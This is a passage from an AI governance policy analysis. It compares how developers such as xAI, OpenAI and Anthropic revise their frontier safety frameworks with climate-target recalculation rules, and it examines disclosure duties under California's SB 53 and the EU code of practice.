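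On 19 March 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired several former Inflection employees. It also made related arrangements with the company. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority treated this as a merger situation but found no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition, according to its *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*. Computer Weekly quotes the regulator's view that acquiring a team with the relevant know-how may count as a merger situation even if the buyer gets no other assets.

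Inflection's pledge did not transfer to Microsoft. Microsoft had its own White House commitments, but nothing in Inflection's policy required it to adopt the start-up's rules. According to the UK government's announcement, both companies separately signed the Seoul commitments two months after the deal. Inflection does not seem to have kept this new promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from early 2025, includes Inflection among the signatories without a published framework, and Zhu's September 2026 collection contains no framework from Inflection either.

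Several other signatories also failed to publish a framework, so the staff's departure may not be why Inflection didn't. Wang and colleagues found no public evidence by the end of 2024 that Inflection was keeping its earlier promise to protect model weights. They didn't score the company before the deal, so we can't tell from their result whether its practices got worse. The people who carry out a promise can move to a company that hasn't made it, as happened here, but this case doesn't establish that anyone changed the promise because of the move.

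**xAI**, Elon Musk's AI company, acquired the parent of the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI's parent in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). xAI weakened more commitments than it strengthened in the first framework it published after each merger.

The timing suggests that the mergers may have played a part, but xAI doesn't cite either one as a reason, and it also weakened commitments between versions when no merger took place. The June 2026 framework uses terms from the EU's code of practice throughout, so European regulation is at least as plausible an explanation. SpaceX was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports that the company warned investors of regulatory risk to its xAI subsidiary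 from European, Californian and New York AI laws. Any of these factors could have shaped the framework.

The June text names the developer as "xAI LLC" and never mentions SpaceX. If another SpaceX subsidiary trained a frontier model, an outsider couldn't tell from the framework whether xAI's rules applied to it. SBTi's new climate standard avoids this problem by setting the boundary at the ultimate parent company. Which subsidiaries the rules cover matters much more than xAI's change of name to SpaceXAI in July, reported in SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

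Because Musk's companies were under common control, SpaceX restated its financial results for every period in the filing as if they had included xAI and X. Investors can therefore compare earlier and later years on the same basis. Readers comparing xAI's safety frameworks have no equivalent restatement.

**OpenAI.** The restructuring of OpenAI in October 2025 is the clearest case of safety promises surviving a change of structure, because two attorneys general required it. OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public mission, under the control of its nonprofit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what had to carry over:

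- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee keeps an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions.
- The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The company must publish the OpenAI Charter, an older statement of the principles behind its mission.
- The nonprofit must give the Attorney General advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

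A California court can settle disputes over the agreement, so some of OpenAI's voluntary promises became enforceable. Delaware's Attorney General also gets advance notice of significant governance changes, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

There is some evidence that the committee has used its powers. Not For Private Gain quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and met no resistance. But the group found no public evidence that the committee has dedicated staff. In September 2026, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The agreement gave OpenAI until late October to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board.

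The memorandum doesn't name the Preparedness Framework, so its notice requirements don't clearly cover revisions to the framework. OpenAI hadn't revised the framework by the time of the group's review, so the document still didn't explain which of the two organisations was responsible for what. The restructuring did remove one older promise, a cap on investors' profits. The cap was an important limit on the company, but it wasn't a commitment about testing, securing or releasing models. OpenAI is reportedly planning a stock-market listing for 2027 or sooner, which would also test whether the committee's powers last.

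Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 is less useful as a test. DeepMind's founders reportedly asked for an ethics board and limits on military use as private terms of the sale, not as a public promise, so outsiders can't compare them with a later version the way Zhu compares frameworks.

None of these cases shows a developer changing a safety framework because of a deal. This is weak evidence that deals don't cause such changes, since there are few cases and xAI doesn't explain its revisions. A deal can also change what a pledge covers without changing its text, as selling a factory does with a climate target, and this is the more practical worry.

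### Where the comparison breaks down

Emissions have an agreed unit and common accounting rules. A company can argue about which tonnes to count, but a tonne in its 2020 report means roughly the same as one in its 2026 report. Scores on AI safety tests are much less stable. xAI's 1-in-20 limit was precise, but it applied to an internal set of questions that outsiders couldn't rerun. If xAI had replaced half the questions with ones that were easier to refuse, its models would have met the same limit more easily.

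Testers also get better at drawing out what a model can do. The same model might score 60% on a dangerous-knowledge exam in January and 75% in June because the testers have found better prompts. This resembles a company getting better data about its past emissions, which in climate accounting would require it to check whether to recalculate its base year. No common rule requires AI developers to retest their earlier models.

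It is also harder to predict when an AI pledge will start to bind than when a climate target will. A company with a 2030 climate target knows years ahead when it will have to report the result, and outsiders can compare its progress with a straight-line path to the target. An AI pledge starts to bind when a model reaches a capability threshold, which could be next month or several years away, and the developer usually runs the test that decides this. A developer may therefore loosen a pledge long before keeping it has required any sacrifice, or suddenly discover that keeping it would mean delaying a release. Stelling and colleagues warn that the difference between adapting a pledge and weakening it matters more when a high-stakes release is close. They also point out that a developer may change what it discloses without changing what it does.

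Some AI rules do set time intervals. Until February 2026, Anthropic had to assess a model fully if it was notably more capable, defined as at least a fourfold increase in "effective compute", or if six months of improvements had accumulated. It now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Zhu found that Anthropic announced the new schedule but never mentioned dropping the fourfold trigger. Outsiders can check a fixed schedule more easily, but a model's abilities may jump between reports.

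### Do climate companies blame their competitors?

The argument that a promise makes no sense unless rivals keep it too is central in the AI cases but less prominent in the climate ones. Shell, Volvo Cars, UBS, HSBC, Wells Fargo and Tractor Supply mainly cited their business plans, customers, suppliers, governments or an acquisition. Executives surveyed by the Conference Board put cost, regulation and technology first. These examples don't show how often other companies use the argument, and companies that complain about cost may partly be complaining about cheaper rivals.

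Companies could also cite competitors as a reason to weaken their climate targets, but a rival's emissions don't make a company's own any less harmful. If an oil producer cuts its output by 100 barrels and competitors sell 60 more, the world still burns 40 fewer, although the promise appeared to save 100. A factory that cuts its emissions has an even stronger reason to keep its target, because burning less gas to make the same product doesn't send customers to competitors unless it raises the price.

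The argument that restraint achieves little if competitors don't share it is stronger for deliberate misuse of AI than for emissions, because a rival's unprotected model can make one developer's refusal to help nearly pointless. But accidents and escapes from human control are more like emissions, since each careless developer adds to the risk. A developer that uses the argument for every danger is therefore applying it too broadly.

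The GHG Protocol's base-year rules don't let a company recalculate its base-year emissions because a rival has started to emit more. In the OpenAI Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building highly capable AI first, and to start assisting it. OpenAI's later competitor clause rests on almost the opposite conclusion about competition.

### A recalculation policy for AI frameworks

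An AI developer could adopt its own version of a recalculation policy in advance, to separate a safer model from an easier test. No developer's framework described here contains one. Adapting the climate rules suggests five parts:

1. **Triggers.** The developer would recalculate after a merger, a sale, or a licence-and-hire deal, after a change to its tests or the models it covers, and after finding a significant error. A more capable model would not be a trigger, just as growth isn't one for a base year. Nor would a rival's release.
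2. **Reference models.** It would keep a fixed set of earlier models and put them through both the old and the new rules.
3. **A significance threshold.** A change would count as significant if it altered the safeguards that any reference model required. Comparing each version with an early one, as well as the last one, would catch several small changes that add up.
4. **A transition rule.** Until the comparison was complete, a model ready for release would have to meet the stricter of the two versions.
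5. **A successor rule.** After a deal, the companies would identify which of them was bound by each commitment, and whether the promise covered the parent company and its other subsidiaries.

Suppose the hypothetical developer that replaced its biology exam with a laboratory trial ran both tests on three reference models. The models scored 70%, 82% and 90% on the exam, which had a threshold of 80%, and only the third crossed the trial's threshold. The second model would then have needed extra safeguards under the old test but not under the new one. That would make the change more than a technical update, though it wouldn't settle whether the old exam was too strict.

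A comparison could also show that an earlier model should have had stronger safeguards. If that model were still in use, the policy would need to require them. Otherwise, the developer would have a good reason not to check.

Developers need to treat competitor clauses separately, for example by keeping a fixed baseline, as OpenAI does for biological risks, and recording any exception for rivals' models apart from it. Readers could then tell whether a model had become safer or only looked acceptable because its competitors were worse. Companies do something similar with carbon offsets when they report their own emissions first and their purchased credits separately.

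The method works better for climate targets because companies can add and subtract tonnes of emissions, while AI developers have no comparable unit for safeguards. Rerunning old models also takes staff and computing power, and a developer could choose reference models that were far from any threshold. An outside evaluator could choose the models instead and keep hazardous results private. Even then, the method would only work for rules that give the same result each time they are applied. OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk would first need a more definite standard.

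## What must a developer disclose when it changes its safety framework?

California requires large AI developers to explain why they made a material change to their safety framework. The EU's code of practice asks for a changelog that covers how and why the framework changed. Neither clearly requires a developer to list every commitment it changed, so a company can probably comply with both while leaving readers to find a weakened commitment themselves.

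### California's thirty-day rule

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It places its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before.

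A large developer must publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

The law doesn't define "material modification". Zhu applies the test to each commitment, but the law applies it to the framework as a whole. A developer could therefore drop one audit, argue that this doesn't materially modify a long document, and publish no justification. The law also doesn't require developers to number versions, mark what changed, or keep old versions public.

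The 30-day deadline for publishing changes may also leave a gap. If a developer loosens a rule about releases on 1 March and releases a model under the new rule on 10 March, it might not have to publish the rule or its reasons for the change until 31 March. The general duty to publish the framework it follows could rule this out, but the wording isn't clear.

A developer may redact its framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

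A developer that fails to publish a required document, or breaks its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it. Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents can report violations to the Attorney General, and the law forbids their employer from retaliating. These employees may be the most likely to notice a change that the published justification left out.

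### The EU's changelog

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies to the most advanced models. It requires every update to a framework, material or not, to have a version number, a date and a changelog describing "how and why" the framework changed. This rule would forbid what Meta did in March 2025, when it replaced its framework with a different text under the same version number.

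Within five business days of approving an update, the developer must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must also assess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think it isn't following the framework or the framework is no longer adequate. The assessment must record any failures to follow the framework and why they happened. This could reveal that a developer has reinterpreted a promise without editing it, but only if the developer accepts that it broke the promise.

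Developers have to disclose much less to the public than to the AI Office. They have to publish only a summary of the framework and its updates, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office could therefore have a complete changelog that is never published.

The code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and notes that xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the rules on revisions. These seven are among the twelve developers whose frameworks Zhu collected. Meta has not signed, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

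The Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act, the law behind the code, since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them.

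These penalties are for breaking the Act, not the code. The European Commission has promised to focus enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the code, so a missing changelog could attract its attention, but it's less clear that this alone could lead to a fine.

### New York and Washington

New York's RAISE Act also requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, according to The Midas Project. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a federal override could remove California's 30-day rule without replacing it.

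Anthropic has proposed a different federal law, under which the largest developers would have to publish a safety framework and could not lie about following it. The main elements the company listed in December 2025 don't include a duty to disclose changes to the framework.

### One revision described in three ways

Zhu distinguishes a justification, which explains why a framework changed, from an enumeration, which lists each change and whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. A changelog can fall anywhere between the two.

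Suppose a developer makes four changes to its framework. Its justification might read:

> Our recent models are much like their predecessors, and repeating every test has delayed releases without revealing new dangers. Under the new framework, we focus our effort where risks are changing.

Its changelog might read:

> We updated our testing schedule to reflect similarities between models, streamlined the approval of cyber safeguards, sped up our reporting and introduced a security audit.

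An enumeration of the same changes would look like this:

| Commitment | Old version | New version | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for biological risks | Before every release | Only if the model used at least twice the computing power of the last one tested | Weaker |
| Release of a model that crosses the cyberattack threshold | An outside evaluator must approve the safeguards | The company's own safety committee must approve them | Weaker |
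| Publication of test results | Within 60 days | Within 30 days | Stronger |
| Security audit | None | Once a year | Added |

All three accounts are truthful. Someone who read only the justification would know that the developer had reduced its testing, but not that it had removed the outside evaluator. The changelog describes approvals as "streamlined" without explaining what changed. The justification would probably meet California's disclosure requirements, and the changelog would probably meet the EU's.

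Some of Anthropic's published accounts of its framework changes are more precise than others. In June 2026, it changed the weapons threshold in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. Zhu reproduces the changelog entry, which gives the reason as "to better track the threat model of concern" but doesn't show whether Anthropic raised or lowered the threshold.

An entry in Anthropic's updates to its safety roadmap comes much closer to listing what changed. It concerns the public version of Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic had planned to update this document within 90 days of relevant internal changes, but in July 2026 it tied the updates to the latest version used in training instead. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it describes both plans, so readers can judge whether it is one.

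### Should developers have to list every change?

Zhu proposes an enumeration duty, which would require a developer to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens that commitment. The list would be in a form that readers could check against the text.

The main argument is that developers can meet the existing duties by describing general themes. Microsoft's February 2026 changelog, for example, omits 13 of the 21 material changes Zhu found. Zhu also saw no sign that developers became more open after SB 53 took effect.

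A list of changes would probably help most with deleted promises, because the new text doesn't show that they were removed. In Zhu's data, developers didn't clearly announce 23 of the 31 removals, or six of the eight cases where they moved a commitment to another document or to a list of recommendations.

Auditors would benefit as well. An auditor checking the invented developer against its new framework would pass it as long as the safety committee had approved the safeguards, and might never learn that an outsider used to approve them.

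The EU may be able to get such lists without a new law. The AI Office receives every version of a signatory's framework, so it could compare them itself, as Zhu points out. It could also interpret the requirement to say "how" the framework changed as a requirement to list each material change. The code supports a demanding interpretation, because signatories agreed to read every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks.

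Listing every change would be little work for companies this large. The longest set of changes in Zhu's data had 86 entries. At half an hour each, that would take one employee about a week, and the developer's own staff should know what they changed. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers a free template based on the EU and Californian rules. Its November version has a changelog section, where a developer could add the old wording, the new wording and whether the change strengthens or weakens the commitment.

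Lawyers' objections may be a bigger obstacle than staff time. If a company labels its own change "weaker", critics, and possibly courts, can quote the label, so the company will be tempted to call the change a "clarification" or "mixed". Some changes are mixed, but requiring companies to publish the old and new wording side by side would make a misleading label easier to challenge, even if people still disagreed about whether the change weakened the framework.

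A duty to list changes could also become a formality. Zhu warns that developers might publish redlines that mark every edit without flagging the important ones. In a complete rewrite, nearly every line would be marked, and a reader could easily miss the change that removed an outside evaluator.

Zhu nevertheless suggests that a redline would satisfy the proposed duty "mechanically". That doesn't fit well with the requirement to state the direction of each change, since a redline shows only how the wording changed. It would be better to require both a redline and a short list of material changes. Readers could use the list to see where to look, and the redline to check that the developer hadn't left anything off it.

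The most serious objection to making developers publicly list every commitment they weaken is that they may promise less. A promise to "take appropriate precautions" is very hard to weaken because it is already vague, so a company that wrote its whole framework this way would rarely have anything to list. An existing developer that switched to vaguer language would have to list that change, but only once, and a new developer could be vague from the start.

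Dropping a promise isn't necessarily a loss if the company wouldn't have kept it, as Williams and Freund argued about Anthropic's pledge to pause. But a law that only requires developers to list changes can't stop them from writing frameworks with no meaningful commitments. Preventing that would require minimum standards for what a framework contains.

The Midas Project wants such standards and points to financial accounting, where an independent board, supervised by a regulator, writes the rules that companies are audited against. It also cites Dean Ball, who disagrees, arguing that SB 53's lack of prescriptive standards may be a strength because AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best ones. An enumeration duty is compatible with Ball's view because it doesn't dictate what a developer must promise.

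### Does the law bind the promise or only its publication?

California requires a developer to keep the promises in its legal framework, but the developer can remove a promise at any time if it publishes a justification. The law sets no standard for the justification, so "we want to release models faster" would apparently be enough. According to a California Legislature analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

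The EU's code restricts revisions more, at least in its wording. Signatories must keep their frameworks "at least state-of-the-art", so a developer that dropped a safeguard and fell well behind other developers could be in breach of the code. But the code defines the state of the art as going beyond "best practice", and best practice depends on what developers of these models accept. If they all dropped the same safeguard, the required standard might fall too.

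A company can keep its more demanding promises out of the framework it uses to comply with the law, as Anthropic did. On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It did so in a new Frontier Compliance Framework, while the Responsible Scaling Policy, which then still contained the promise to pause, would remain its "voluntary safety policy".

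In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 ensured that developers' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Two months later, Anthropic openly dropped its promise to pause. The law probably didn't require it to disclose this change, because the promise was in its voluntary policy. But that policy arguably also fits the law's broad definition of a framework, which covers any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk.

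The Midas Project calls Anthropic's compliance framework significantly thinner than its voluntary policy, and complains that the framework defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic responds that the voluntary policy describes what it thinks best practice should be, which can go beyond what the law requires. A company might well publish fewer ambitious goals if a court could enforce all of them. But limiting enforcement to what the law requires leaves the company's most demanding promises with less legal protection than its other commitments.

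Even for voluntary policies, SB 53 prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic can therefore drop a voluntary promise, but it can't knowingly claim to be keeping one it has broken.

Having two documents also makes revisions harder to follow. Anthropic redefined its threshold for automated research in the voluntary policy on 2 April 2026 but did not revise the matching threshold in the compliance framework until 8 June, so the two documents seem to have used different definitions for about two months. For the next change, in July, the gap between the two updates was 16 days.

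Outsiders can't easily check this without the compliance framework's first three versions, which Anthropic withdrew. SB 53 doesn't appear to forbid withdrawing earlier versions. Anthropic promises in the framework to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update, which is slightly more than California requires.

### Complaints and enforcement

In late August 2026, within a month of gaining its new powers, the AI Office sent formal requests for information to AI developers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring of released models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission has not named the recipients.

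Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that developers of the riskiest models received extra questions about Article 55 of the AI Act, the main legal basis for the code's safety frameworks. The AI Office may therefore have asked about revisions, but neither account mentions them. The requests are a preliminary step and don't mean that a company has broken the law.

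Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which helped organize a letter urging the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

Outsiders have few ways to complain to the AI Office about a missing changelog. Its general complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models. Businesses that build products on such models can use a separate channel, and employees and contractors can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool. None of these formal channels is specifically for researchers or campaign groups that compare old and new frameworks, as Zhu and The Midas Project do.

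The Midas Project has made public allegations that would be relevant to California's requirement that developers comply with their frameworks. Besides its complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, it accuses Google of failing to publish a new risk evaluation when Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode in February 2026. Google's framework promises an evaluation when an update brings "a material increase in performance". The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

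Google first replied that its earlier evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then added that it had done more. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate safety documentation, which led The Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. Google may have done the tests it promised, but outsiders can't confirm this from its replies.

xAI's June 2026 revision is the clearest test of California's 30-day rule. It would be hard to describe dropping the numerical limit on dishonesty as immaterial. The deadline for a justification was 30 July, but Zhu, whose collection runs to September, found no account of the revision.

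xAI very likely passes the law's revenue test, since the law counts the revenue of affiliates such as SpaceX. If it also passes the computing test, it seems to have missed the duty to publish a justification, unless it published one that Zhu didn't find. Its previous revision, dated 30 December 2025, came two days before the law took effect.

It is harder to tell whether xAI met the EU's rules, because it could have given the AI Office a changelog without publishing it. In California, the Attorney General would have to bring a case, and xAI could pay at most $1 million for one missing justification.
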